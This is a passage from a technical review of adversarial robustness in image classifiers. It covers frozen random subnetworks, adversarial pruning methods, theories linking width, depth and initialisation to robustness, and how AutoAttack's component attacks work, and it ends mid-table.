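The mask search works on any fixed weights, including trained ones. Fu and colleagues found that the most robust subnetworks came from adversarially trained networks at every remaining ratio. Subnetworks from naturally trained networks were less robust than those from random networks, and the gap widened when the perturbation limit rose from 8/255 to 12/255 and 16/255. But they were still fairly robust, while the naturally trained dense networks had almost zero robust accuracy. Removing connections can therefore make a network much more robust without changing the remaining weights.

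To explain the ranking, Fu and colleagues measured how strongly dense ResNet18 networks with random, naturally trained and adversarially trained weights react to noise. They added random noise of size $\varepsilon$ to images, passed the clean and noisy versions through each network, and calculated the normalised distance between the outputs of the last convolutional layer. The distances were large in the naturally trained network and small in the adversarially trained one. They infer that subnetworks of a noise-sensitive network are likely to be less robust.

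This is weak evidence, because random noise is much milder than an attack. In a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values with weights of equal magnitude, an attack that moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction changes the sum about $\sqrt{3072}\approx55$ times as much as typical random noise of the same size. The measurement also concerns the dense networks, and the naturally trained one shows how different a subnetwork can be from the network around it. Measuring how the subnetworks respond to adversarial perturbations would test the explanation more directly.

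Variation in the size of the weights may also be part of the reason. The random networks in this comparison used signed constants as weights, the best initialisation Fu and colleagues tried, whereas trained weights vary in size. A random network with Kaiming normal weights might therefore do no better than the naturally trained one. However, unequal sizes cannot be a serious handicap in general, because adversarially trained weights are also unequal and give the best subnetworks.

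In *S2AP*, Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also compared random with adversarially trained weights. In both cases they searched ResNet18 for subnetworks for 20 epochs. For the trained weights, they first trained the network adversarially for 100 epochs, then searched it with HYDRA, the method of Sehwag and colleagues, and fine-tuned the resulting subnetworks for another 100 epochs. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255; SVHN is a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street.

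| Dataset | Weights kept | Frozen random weights | Trained weights, before fine-tuning | Trained weights, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 33.58% | 48.56% | 47.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 34.42% | 47.41% | 46.76% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 34.90% | 45.55% | 42.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 32.66% | 35.15% | 36.10% |
| SVHN | 20% | 44.60% | 45.74% | 42.56% |
| SVHN | 10% | 44.07% | 45.61% | 41.83% |
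| SVHN | 5% | 42.78% | 44.53% | 40.53% |
| SVHN | 1% | 41.59% | 40.85% | 40.83% |

On CIFAR-10, trained weights beat untrained ones by 15 points when the mask keeps 20% of the weights, and by 2.5 points when it keeps 1%. Fine-tuning hardly helps, so nearly all of the advantage comes from training the weights before the mask search. Fine-tuning helped much more in VGG16, an older convolutional network without shortcuts between layers, where it raised the robust accuracy of the 1% HYDRA subnetwork from 20.54% to 33.24%.

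The comparison also puts the random network at a disadvantage. It learned only during 20 epochs of search, compared with 220 epochs of learning for the finished HYDRA network and 160 epochs of search in the experiments of Fu and colleagues. The initial scores may disadvantage it further. Piras and colleagues describe setting them in proportion to the weights, whose sizes partly reflect their importance in a trained network but not in a random one.

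Surprisingly, on SVHN the frozen subnetworks are more robust than the fine-tuned ones at every ratio. All but the 1% subnetwork are also more robust than the adversarially trained dense ResNet18, whose robust accuracy is 42.08%. Piras and colleagues describe the frozen subnetworks as less accurate overall, which is true on unmodified images. At a ratio of 20%, the frozen subnetwork classifies 85.02% of these correctly and the fine-tuned one 92.71%. Overfitting during the long adversarial training could explain why the trained networks are less robust. Fine-tuning lowered robust accuracy by about three to four percentage points at ratios of 5% and above, which fits this explanation.

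### Whether adversarial training needs extra weights

Fu and colleagues also conclude from the trained networks that decent robustness requires overparameterisation during adversarial training, meaning that more weights are trained than are finally kept. Their evidence is that in ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, subnetworks of the adversarially trained network were more robust than fine-tuned subnetworks of the same size. Both procedures search the whole network for a mask and include adversarial training, but the first trains all 11 million weights, while fine-tuning trains only the kept weights.

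The order of the steps also differs. Searching in a trained network fits the mask to the final weights, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights after the mask has been fitted to them. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the first procedure does better because it trains more weights or because it chooses the mask last.

Even if the extra weights are the cause, they may help without being necessary. Liu and colleagues trained a small version of ResNet-34, with 201,078 weights, from scratch. On CIFAR-10 it reached 42.01% under AutoAttack, close to the 43.26% of the full network and the 42.73% of a HYDRA subnetwork about as large as the small network. On CIFAR-100, the small network scored 28.46%, the HYDRA subnetwork 33.00% and the full network 36.63%. Training a large network first seems to help mainly on the harder task, where a small one has more difficulty fitting the data.

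Experiments that only prune a large trained network cannot answer this question. For instance, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, adversarially trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits, removed the 80% of weights with the smallest magnitudes and retrained the rest. Accuracy under PGD fell only from 91.17% to 89.59%, so the network did not need most of its weights after the initial training. It may not have needed them during it either, because Dangarikar and Merkel did not train an equally small network from scratch for comparison.

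A better test would be to take the mask found in an adversarially trained network, return the kept weights to their initial values, and train only those. Earlier work on adversarial lottery tickets did something similar. Fu and colleagues cite a 2020 method by Li, Wang and colleagues that trained a subnetwork with 20% of WideResNet32's weights and reached 50.48% accuracy under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10. Their own frozen subnetwork reached 51.39% with half as many weights, and their adversarially trained dense network reached 52.27%. The trained subnetwork came within two points of the dense network, which suggests that a good mask can replace most of the extra weights, although the two results come from different training procedures.

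### Frozen subnetworks against methods that prune and train

The best-known methods for making networks both small and robust train the weights as well as choosing which to keep. HYDRA does the two in separate stages. FlyingBird chooses the connections during adversarial training and can change them as the weights develop. ATMC combines adversarial training with pruning and can also store the weights at lower precision. Liu and colleagues compared these methods on ResNet-34 with 1% of the weights kept, using AutoAttack.

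| Method | Weights | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyingBird | trained | 45.86% | 35.91% | 37.70% |
| HYDRA | trained | 42.73% | 33.00% | 43.18% |
| ATMC | trained | 34.58% | 25.37% | 23.52% |
| Binary subnetwork | frozen | 45.06% | 34.83% | 33.04% |
| RST | frozen | 34.95% | 21.96% | 17.54% |

HYDRA, ATMC and the binary subnetwork all use the layer rule with $p=0.1$. The binary subnetwork comes within about a point of FlyingBird on both CIFAR datasets. It beats HYDRA on both but is ten points behind it on ImageNet100. RSTs, which keep the same share of weights in every layer, match only ATMC, and only on CIFAR-10.

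Differences in training length may have affected these results. Liu and colleagues searched for their binary subnetwork for 400 epochs on CIFAR. They list 100 epochs for FlyingBird, 110 for HYDRA and 200 for ATMC, but do not make clear whether these figures apply to CIFAR as well as ImageNet100. If they do, the binary subnetwork had two to four times as many epochs as the other methods on the datasets where it did well. On ImageNet100 it had 100 epochs, about as many as FlyingBird and HYDRA, and both did better. Trained weights may therefore have a larger advantage on CIFAR than the table shows.

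The ranking changes completely if the finished network may have only two weight values per layer. Under this restriction, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls to 34.37% for FlyingBird, 29.28% for HYDRA and 24.62% for ATMC, far below the frozen binary subnetwork's 45.06%. For FlyingBird and HYDRA, Liu and colleagues used a standard technique that keeps a full-precision number for each weight during training but uses only its sign to calculate the output. A small training step therefore often has no effect on the output, but occasionally reverses a weight's sign. A mask search avoids these reversals because it only adds or removes connections. If the weights must be binary, searching a random network seems better than training one, at least with these training methods.

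### Where adversarial pruning stands

*Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) surveys and benchmarks methods that prune networks while preserving robustness. It reports that developers had tested only nine of 26 methods with AutoAttack. The 2025 journal version gives AutoAttack results at 8/255 for ten methods that remove individual weights. The table shows four of these methods on CIFAR-10, together with a simple baseline that removes the smallest-magnitude weights and divides the kept weights among the layers using LAMP, a formula that takes little compute.

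| Method | ResNet18, 10% kept | ResNet18, 1% kept | VGG16, 10% kept | VGG16, 1% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 45.40% | 45.50% | 42.83% | 42.02% |
| FlyingBird | 46.49% | 42.02% | 43.95% | 40.49% |
| HYDRA | 43.34% | 38.80% | 43.81% | 35.56% |
| Magnitude pruning with LAMP | 42.19% | 36.98% | 40.12% | 33.07% |
| RST | 14.31% | 15.16% | 26.99% | 14.80% |

HARP learns scores much as HYDRA does, but it also learns how many weights each layer should keep. HARP and FlyingBird are the only methods in the benchmark above 40% when 1% of the weights remain. According to the benchmark paper, this may be because both adapt the share of weights kept in each layer. The baseline results support this explanation, since LAMP raised the robust accuracy of magnitude pruning from 30.04% to 36.98% with 1% of ResNet18's weights kept. Dividing the weights well among the layers is thus important for trained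 networks too, although it had a modest effect on HYDRA in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

The RST figures probably reflect a failed reproduction. Fu and colleagues reported 45.30% for ResNet18 at a ratio of 10%, 31 points higher than the benchmark's result. The benchmark paper acknowledges problems reproducing RSTs, estimates the shortfall at around 15 points, and invites others to submit the original networks. At a ratio of 1%, Liu and colleagues obtained 31.98% and Piras and colleagues 32.66%, roughly twice the benchmark's 15.16%.

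The architecture cannot explain the disagreement. In the benchmark, RSTs are more robust in VGG16 than in ResNet18 at a ratio of 10%. In Piras and colleagues' experiments, they are much less robust in VGG16, at 13.17% against 34.42%. Frozen weights can also be competitive in VGG16 on SVHN, where the benchmark reports 43.99% for the RST, 44.00% for HARP and 45.85% for HYDRA at a ratio of 10%.

The 11-point gap between Fu and colleagues' result and that of the 20-epoch search at a ratio of 10% remains unexplained. The most obvious cause is that Fu and colleagues searched for longer, but they also used a different network, a pre-activation ResNet18. Repeating their experiment with several search lengths and their other settings unchanged would show how much of the gap is due to the extra epochs.

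S2AP, the method that Piras and colleagues propose, tries to make mask searches more stable. Because a mask keeps only the highest scores, a small change in the scores can swap many connections. The method therefore looks for scores that still give a low loss after the worst small shift $z$:

$$\min_s \max_{z}\ \hat L\big(w\odot M(s+z,k)\big)\quad\text{with}\quad \|z_l\|\le\gamma\|s_l\|\ \text{in every layer } l .$$

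Here $\hat L$ is the loss on adversarially perturbed images, $M$ turns the scores into a mask that keeps $k$ weights, and $\gamma$ limits the shift in proportion to the size of the layer's scores. At each step, the method shifts the scores in the direction that raises the loss, computes the update at the shifted scores, and then removes the shift. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, this lengthened the search from 3.27 to 3.96 hours.

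With fine-tuning, S2AP improved HARP and HYDRA by 0.5 to 1.3 points in ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Part of this gain came from the fine-tuning, which applied a similar technique to the weights. Before fine-tuning, S2AP's effect on HARP ranged from −0.6 to +0.9 points. In frozen random ResNet18s, S2AP raised the result by up to half a point at ratios of 5% to 20% but lowered it by 1.6 points at 1%. S2AP's more stable search therefore did not close the gap between random and trained weights in these experiments.

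Training the weights also makes whole-channel pruning practical, which it was not in random networks. Piras and colleagues used HARP to remove enough channels from an adversarially trained ResNet18 to cut its operations to a fifteenth. The pruned network had a robust accuracy of 48.28%, compared with 49.36% for the dense network. This is a strong reason to train the weights if the goal is a network that runs faster on ordinary hardware.

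### Sharing one random network among tasks

With frozen weights, a new task needs only a new mask, because searching for a mask does not change the network that the other tasks use. A mask takes one bit per weight, whereas a trained weight usually takes 32 bits, so each new task adds about 3% of the dense network's size.

Suppose a device needs a separate ResNet18 for each of three tasks. Three trained dense networks, with 11.17 million weights each, together take about 134 megabytes. One shared random network takes 44.7 megabytes and the three masks take 1.4 megabytes each, for a total of 48.9. If the random weights are signed constants, they need only one bit each, and a device that can generate them from a seed does not have to store them at all. Each task also needs its own batch normalisation statistics and an output layer to match its number of classes.

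Freezing the weights saves less storage when the trained network is also sparse. A trained subnetwork with 5% of ResNet18's weights needs about 2.2 megabytes for the weights and, with good compression, 0.4 megabytes for the mask. A frozen subnetwork needs only the mask, so it is between six and seven times smaller, rather than 32 times. Storing the trained weights at lower precision would narrow the difference further.

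One could also share an adversarially trained network and search it for a mask for each new task. This would be attractive because trained weights give the best masks on their own dataset. Fu and colleagues tested whether the benefit carries over to other datasets:

| Dataset used to train the shared ResNet18 | Dataset used to find the mask | Result compared with a shared random network |
|---|---|---|
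| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | less robust at every ratio tested, by 1.68 points at 5% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | less robust, by up to 2.75 points |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | less robust at every ratio tested |

For CIFAR-100, they replaced the last layer of the trained network with a new random one before the search. Searching for a mask in a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-100 gave the best results on that dataset, so training helped only when it used images from the same task. Weights trained on one of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were worse for the other than random weights, even though the two datasets contain similar photographs.

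However, the losses are small, and each trained network was fitted to only one dataset. Adversarial training on several datasets at once, or on a larger and more varied one, might produce weights that suit new tasks better than random weights do. Fu and colleagues did not test this. Their results support sharing a random network when the tasks are not known in advance, because its weights are not specialised for some other task.

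## Width, depth and initialisation when the whole network is trained

When training can change every weight, researchers disagree about whether wider networks are more robust. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks fail under adversarial training where larger ones succeed. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from experiments with WideResNet-34s of different widths, trained on CIFAR-10 with TRADES. The wider networks had worse perturbation stability, meaning perturbations affected their predictions more. The paper explains this with a theoretical result linking greater width to outputs that change faster around each image. A 2021 bound by Huang and colleagues also worsens with width, and exponentially with depth.

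Zhu, Liu and colleagues tried to resolve the disagreement in *Robustness in deep learning* (2022). In their theory, extra width first harms robustness and then improves it, and the effect of depth depends on how the weights were initialised.

### What perturbation stability measures

Zhu and colleagues define the perturbation stability of a network $f$ as

$$\mathcal{P}(f,\epsilon)=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_x f(x)^{\top}(x-\hat x)\big\|_2 ,$$

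where $x$ is an image and $\hat x$ is a random point within distance $\epsilon$ of it. The gradient measures how fast each output changes with each pixel, so the product is approximately the change in the outputs caused by the random perturbation. The expectation averages over images, perturbations and initial weights. Despite the name, a larger value means a less stable network.

A network that gives the same outputs for every image has a perturbation stability of zero, the best possible value. The small networks of Mądry and colleagues failed similarly, predicting one class for every image. Perturbation stability therefore cannot detect the failure that made larger networks look necessary. The two findings may be compatible, because width could help a network classify the original images correctly while making its outputs easier to change.

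Perturbation stability uses random perturbations instead of attacks, but a lower value still means smaller gradients on average. This is because, although attacks have a much larger effect, the ratio of the two effects for a single output with a fixed gradient depends only on the number of pixel values. However, the average can hide images with unusually large gradients. The measure also ignores how the gradient changes on the way to the perturbed image and how close the image is to a decision boundary.

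### A bound for three initialisations

The main theorem concerns lazy training, in which the weights stay close to their initial values while the network learns. This happens in very wide networks with common initialisations, because many tiny weight changes can together change the output a lot. Lazy training makes the network much easier to analyse, since the trained network still resembles the random one.

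Zhu and colleagues consider fully connected ReLU networks with $L$ layers, $d$ inputs, $m$ units in each hidden layer and $o$ outputs. The images have length 1, and the initial weights are normally distributed with standard deviation $\beta_1$ in the first layer, $\beta$ in the middle layers and $\beta_L$ in the last. Up to a constant factor, the bound is

$$\frac{\mathcal P(f,\epsilon)}{\epsilon}\;\lesssim\;\Big(\sqrt{L^3m^2\beta_1^2\beta_L^2}\;e^{-m/L^3}+\sqrt{m\,o\,\beta_1^2\beta_L^2}\Big)\,\gamma^{L-2},\qquad \gamma=\beta\sqrt{\tfrac m2}.$$

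The second term in the brackets is the sensitivity of the random network before training. ReLU sets about half the units to zero, so each middle layer multiplies the squared length of a small perturbation by $m\beta^2/2 = \gamma^2$ on average. Together, the $L-2$ middle layers change the length by a factor of $\gamma^{L-2}$.

The first term limits how far training can move the gradient from its initial value. In the proof, its exponential factor comes from the probability of a large move, which shrinks exponentially as $m/L^3$ grows. The term therefore becomes negligible in networks that are wide for their depth.

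| Initialisation | Standard deviation in middle layers | $\gamma$ | Bound on $\mathcal P/\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | $\sqrt{1/m}$ | 0.71 | $\big(\sqrt{L^3m/d}\;e^{-m/L^3}+\sqrt{o/d}\big)\,0.71^{\,L-2}$ |
| He | $\sqrt{2/m}$ | 1 | $\sqrt{L^3m/d}\;e^{-m/L^3}+\sqrt{o/d}$ |
| NTK | $\sqrt{2/m}$ | 1 | $\sqrt{L^3m/o}\;e^{-m/L^3}+1$ |

He initialisation is also called Kaiming normal. NTK (neural tangent kernel) initialisation differs from it only in the first and last layers. The neural tangent kernel is the standard theory of lazy training.

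### The effect of width

In all three bounds, width appears only in the factor $\sqrt m\,e^{-m/L^3}$. Its logarithm, $\tfrac12\ln m-m/L^3$, is largest where $1/(2m)=1/L^3$, so each bound peaks at $m=L^3/2$. That is 32 units per layer for a network with four layers and 500 for one with ten. The table shows the two terms of the He bound for four layers and ten outputs, both multiplied by $\sqrt d$ and ignoring the unknown constants.

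| Units per layer | Term for training | Term for the random network |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 24.9 | 3.2 |
| 32 | 27.4 | 3.2 |
| 64 | 23.5 | 3.2 |
| 128 | 12.2 | 3.2 |
| 256 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 512 | 0.1 | 3.2 |

Increasing the width from about 32 to 512 units improves the bound, but widening the network further has almost no effect. The two earlier bounds instead grow as $\sqrt m$ in wide networks, so making the layers four times wider doubles them. According to Zhu and colleagues, the bound in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* also requires $m/(\log m)^6\ge L^{12}$. A four-layer network would need more than $10^{16}$ units per layer to meet this condition, so the theorem cannot explain the results from real WideResNets.

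Zhu and colleagues define overparameterisation as having more weights than training examples, and they call the rising part of their curve underparameterised and the falling part overparameterised. But the peak, at a width of $L^3/2$, does not depend on the number of examples. On the 60,000 images of MNIST, the four-layer network has about 27,000 weights at its peak, fewer than one for every two images. The ten-layer network has about 2.4 million, or 40 per image, so by their definition it is overparameterised at the width where the bound is worst.

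The mathematical support for the rising part is also weaker. The proof uses lemmas with a parameter that must lie between a multiple of $d/\log m$ and a multiple of $m/(L^3\log m)$. Such a value exists only if $m$ is at least of order $dL^3$, or roughly 50,000 for a four-layer network on MNIST. The unstated constants might lower this figure, but a width of 32 is more than 1,000 times smaller. The evidence for an initial rise is therefore mainly experimental.

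### The effect of depth

With He or NTK initialisation, greater depth increases the bound, because $\sqrt{L^3}$ grows and the exponential factor takes effect only at larger widths. With LeCun initialisation, the factor $0.71^{\,L-2}$ counteracts this increase by shrinking with depth, to about 1/16 at ten layers.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that depth improves robustness exponentially under LeCun initialisation. Their bound supports this for very deep or very wide networks, but not for every network of moderate size. With 64 units per layer and ten outputs, the LeCun bound (again multiplied by $\sqrt d$) rises from 3 at two layers to 23 at six, and is still 15 at ten layers.

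The benefit of the factor of 1/16 is also doubtful. Smaller weights shrink the untrained network's outputs as much as its response to perturbations, so its predicted labels are no harder to change. Training then has to enlarge the outputs before it can fit the labels. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that ReLU halves the signal's energy in every layer, which makes deep networks with LeCun initialisation hard to train. They recommend a compromise between robustness and ease of training.

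### How the predictions held up

To test the theory, Zhu and colleagues trained fully connected networks with two to ten layers and 16 to 16,384 units per layer on MNIST for 50 epochs. At all five depths, perturbation stability first rose and then fell as width increased. It rose with depth under He initialisation and fell under LeCun initialisation, as predicted.

The predicted position of the peak is less convincing. For two layers, $L^3/2$ is 4, which is below the smallest width in the experiment, so the measured value should have fallen from the start. Since it rose first, the formula can at best be correct up to a constant.

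The pattern was weaker in ResNets. ResNet-34 was less stable than ResNet-18, in line with the theory for He initialisation, but the peak in width was barely visible. This matters because the dispute over width concerns residual networks. The experiments also used no adversarial training or attacks, so they do not show whether robust accuracy would follow the same curve.

Zhu and colleagues also studied two-layer networks whose initial weights were small enough to put them outside the lazy regime. With a standard deviation of $1/m^2$, for example, the weights change greatly relative to their initial size. The bound and the measured perturbation stability then both fall from the start as width increases. The theorem covers only early training and needs many more units than the square of the number of training images, which is 3.6 billion for MNIST. The stated rate of improvement, $m^{-2.5}$,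 also seems too fast because it leaves out the larger of the bound's two terms, which falls only as $m^{-1.5}$. The experiments showed less difference between initialisations than the theory predicted.

### Initial weights and training time

A second theory connects initialisation with worst-case perturbations. Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, consider a network with $T$ layers after $t$ epochs of gradient descent. They prove that a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ changes the output by at most

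$$\epsilon\prod_{i=1}^{T}\Big(2^t\,\big\|W_0^{(i)}\big\|+2^{t+1}\,\big\|W_*^{(i)}\big\|\Big).$$

Here $W_0^{(i)}$ is the initial weight matrix of layer $i$, $W_*^{(i)}$ is the local optimum that training approaches, and the norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen an input vector. Ennadir and colleagues infer that networks become more vulnerable with larger initial weights and with longer training.

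The proof first bounds the change in the output by $\epsilon$ times the product of the trained matrices' norms, which holds because common activation functions cannot enlarge the difference between two inputs. It then bounds those norms. If the learning rate is small enough for the loss, a matrix's norm after one gradient step is at most twice its previous norm plus the norm of $W_*$. Repeating this $t$ times gives the powers of two.

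The second step makes the bound extremely loose. For the two-layer networks and 300 epochs used in the main experiments, the bound is about $4\times10^{181}\,\epsilon$ if every norm in the formula is 1. If training has reached the optimum, the first step alone gives a bound of $\epsilon$.

Ennadir and colleagues also give a sharper bound, which replaces $2^t$ with $(1+\eta\lambda)^t$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ limits how fast the gradient can change. They suggest that this bound grows only linearly with $t$ when the learning rate is small, but the linear approximation requires $t\eta\lambda$ to be well below 1. With their learning rate of 0.01, 300 epochs and $\lambda=1$, the linear formula gives 4, while the exact factor is about 20.

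The effect of training time reverses if the loss is assumed to be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere and has a single minimum. The factor multiplying the initial norm then shrinks with every epoch, so longer training erases the influence of the initial weights. Neural network losses are generally not convex, so this version does not describe them either, but it shows that the growth in the first bound comes from pessimistic assumptions about training. Because the first bound is only an upper bound, its growth with $t$ does not establish that vulnerability grows.

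The experiments are better evidence. Most of them used graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph from their features and links. The nodes in the Cora and CiteSeer datasets are publications linked by citations, and the attacker could change between 10% and 40% of the links. Ennadir and colleagues drew the initial weights from normal distributions with different variances and repeated each experiment ten times. Attacks reduced accuracy more when the variance was larger. At the two largest attack budgets, the choice of variance made a difference of 5 to 15 points. As training continued, accuracy under attack rose and then declined, while accuracy without an attack levelled off.

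The reported gaps in robustness between initialisations are up to 50% overall, with one larger gap on images. On MNIST, fully connected networks with four kinds of initialisation had similar natural accuracy, but their accuracy under PGD at $\epsilon=0.1$ differed by around 60 points.

Part of that gap may come from the attack. PGD used 100 steps of size 0.1, each as large as the perturbation limit, so it could not easily make small corrections. Some initialisations may also have led to outputs large enough for PGD to fail, a problem that Croce and Hein identified. Repeating the test with AutoAttack would show how much of the gap is real. These networks were also trained without adversarial examples, and adversarial training might reduce the differences.

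### Model size in recent experiments

Larger trained models tend to be more robust to altered images, at least when the alterations do not target the model. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image classifiers with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the alteration, and fitted it with

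$$\text{attack success rate (\%)}=141.18-13.39\,\log_{10}(\text{number of parameters}).$$

A model ten times as large thus has an attack success rate about 13 percentage points lower. Larger models are usually trained on more data too. When Zimmerli and colleagues accounted for both factors, a tenfold increase in size still lowered the rate by 12.5 points, while a tenfold increase in data lowered it by only half a point. Robustness also improved with size among the four DINOv2 models, which give the cleanest comparison because they were all trained on the same 142 million images.

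Individual models can be far from the fitted line. For Swinv2-L, which has 198 million parameters, the formula predicts an attack success rate of 30%, but the measured rate was 16.8%. The difference is as large as the predicted effect of making a model ten times bigger, so architecture and training can affect the success rate as much as size does.

The alterations included colour changes, semi-transparent geometric patterns, inserted objects, image corruptions and artistic renditions. None used the model's gradients, and their size was not limited. The formula therefore describes a different kind of robustness from accuracy under PGD or AutoAttack, and Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work. They cite two studies that used AutoAttack. In one, the robust accuracy of adversarially trained WideResNets on CIFAR-10 rose with model and dataset size, levelling off near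 90%. In the other, larger models were generally more robust on ImageNet. These results support Mądry and colleagues more directly than the 36-model comparison does.

Size predicts robustness less reliably in language models. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked three reward models, which score the answers of other language models. The three had 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and, as far as the researchers know, no adversarial training. One kind of attack edited a bad answer to make it outscore a good one, and the 3-billion-parameter model generally withstood such attacks best. Another attack, which inserted an unrelated sentence into a good answer, raised the answer's score more often in larger models.

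Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the largest came from a different Llama release than the other two. Still, the results show that not every increase in size improves robustness to every attack.

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, argue for such a rule in a different setting, where a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt. For a simplified transformer, they derive a bound in which the tolerable task shift grows with the square root of the attention-head dimension, a measure of width. They also mislabelled some of the examples given to 21 language models and measured the largest share of wrong labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%. In one family, with eight examples, this share rose from 44% to 51% to 59% as the models grew from 0.5 to 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. With four examples, however, the 3-billion-parameter model tolerated slightly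 more wrong labels than the 7-billion-parameter one (60% against 57%).

A model that stays accurate when most of its examples are wrong must rely on what it learned before seeing them. The larger models may therefore have been robust to the attack because they did not use the examples. The threshold also affects the comparison between families, because a model with less than 70% accuracy on correct examples scores close to zero however sensitive it is to wrong labels. This makes the reported correlation of 0.90 between ordinary accuracy and robustness less informative.

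### What carries over to frozen weights

The lazy-training part of Zhu and colleagues' theorem does not apply to robust scratch tickets, even though the remaining weights keep their initial values. Zhu and colleagues consider training lazy when the size of the change in the weights, divided by the size of the initial weights, is small. Removing a weight changes it to zero. If all weights in a layer have the same magnitude and the mask keeps a share $r$ of them, the ratio is $\sqrt{1-r}$, which is 0.89 when 20% of the weights remain and 0.995 when 1% remain. A mask search therefore changes the network greatly, and the peak at $L^3/2$ cannot be used to choose the random network's width.

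The second term of the bound describes the dense random network before the search. With He initialisation, its average sensitivity is the same at every width and depth. The same holds for a random mask if the initial weights include the correction for the remaining ratio. But the calculation assumes that the mask is independent of the weights, which is not true of a learned mask. An adversarial search presumably finds connections that respond less to perturbations than random ones, but this theory cannot predict how much less.

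The first of the two steps in Ennadir and colleagues' proof holds for any fully connected network, including a masked one, but the second does not apply when the weights are frozen. If the weights are signed constants and the mask keeps a fixed number per layer, the sum of the squared weights stays the same however long the search runs. The largest factor by which a layer can lengthen a perturbation may still depend on which weights the mask keeps. In networks with batch normalisation, the product of the weight norms is not a valid bound anyway, because normalisation rescales the signal after each layer. The proof therefore gives little reason to start with small weights in most of the ResNets in the mask-search experiments.

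Random-features regression, in which the hidden weights stay random and only the last layer is trained, more closely resembles the mask search. Zhu and colleagues cite work by Hassani and Javanmard in which overparameterisation harmed the robustness of such models under adversarial training. The harm may not carry over to a mask search, which has more freedom because it can choose the connections in every layer. But the result is a reason not to assume that a larger random network is always more robust.

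The experiments on dense models of different sizes do not settle the question either, because a larger trained network uses all its additional weights, whereas a subnetwork of a larger random network need not have more weights. The width experiment proposed earlier, which keeps a fixed number of weights in each layer, would study such subnetworks and could measure stability as well as robust accuracy. To measure stability, one would divide the gap between the two highest outputs for each test image by the length of that gap's gradient with respect to the image. This ratio estimates how far the image is from the decision boundary and, unlike perturbation stability, does not change when all the outputs grow by the same factor. If both robust accuracy and the ratio on correctly classified images rose with width, the wider random networks would be producing more stable classifiers.

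## Testing whether the robustness is real

An image counts towards robust accuracy if the attack finds no adversarial example within the perturbation limit, even if one exists. A network whose adversarial examples are hard for an attack to find can therefore score as well as a robust network, and distinguishing the two requires a variety of attacks.

### How an attack's gradients fail

PGD normally tries to raise the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient with respect to the image is

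$$\nabla_x L=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

Here $z_i$ is the network's output for class $i$, $p_i$ is the probability that softmax computes from it, and $y$ is the correct class. When the network is very confident in the correct class, $p_y$ is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so the whole gradient is small. A small gradient alone does not stop PGD, which uses only the gradient's sign, but rounding can. In 32-bit arithmetic, $p_y$ becomes exactly 1 once $z_y$ exceeds the other outputs by about 17, and the first term disappears. At a lead of about 100, the other probabilities also become zero, and the attack has no direction to move in.

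Multiplying all of a network's outputs by 100 turns a lead of 1 for the top output into a lead of 100. This changes no predicted labels, but it can make the gradients that PGD uses vanish. Croce and Hein found this problem in a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. Nearly every entry of its gradient was zero, so PGD hardly worked, and dividing the outputs by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. Frozen subnetworks with ±1 weights may have a similar problem if they lack a final normalisation layer, because their outputs can be more than ten times as large as with Kaiming constants.

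### What each part of AutoAttack adds

The first of AutoAttack's four attacks keeps the cross-entropy loss but adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$, long enough to cross the box of allowed perturbations. It checks its progress after 22, 41 and 57 of its 100 steps, and more often after that. At each check, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then continues from the best point so far.

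The second attack uses the same step rule with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest outputs. If the correct class has an output of 8 and the next two have 5 and 2, the loss is −0.5. Outputs of 800, 500 and 200 give −0.5 as well, so large outputs cannot hide the gradient. AutoAttack runs a version that aims at one wrong class at a time, for nine classes.

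Changing an attack's loss lowers measured robustness more than changing its step size. Across 43 defended networks, Croce and Hein measured an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with the best fixed-step PGD on the cross-entropy loss. An automatic step size lowered this to 54.00%, and adding a new loss lowered it to 48.53%.

FAB, the third attack, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer, and succeeds if that perturbation is within the limit. It uses the gradients of the outputs instead of the gradient of a loss. Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes to the image and keeps those that help.

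AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. The table shows how much the attacks' results can differ on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of about 8/255. The networks tested are from Mądry and colleagues, Atzmon and colleagues, and a 2020 defence by Xiao and colleagues.

| Network | No attack | Cross-entropy | DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
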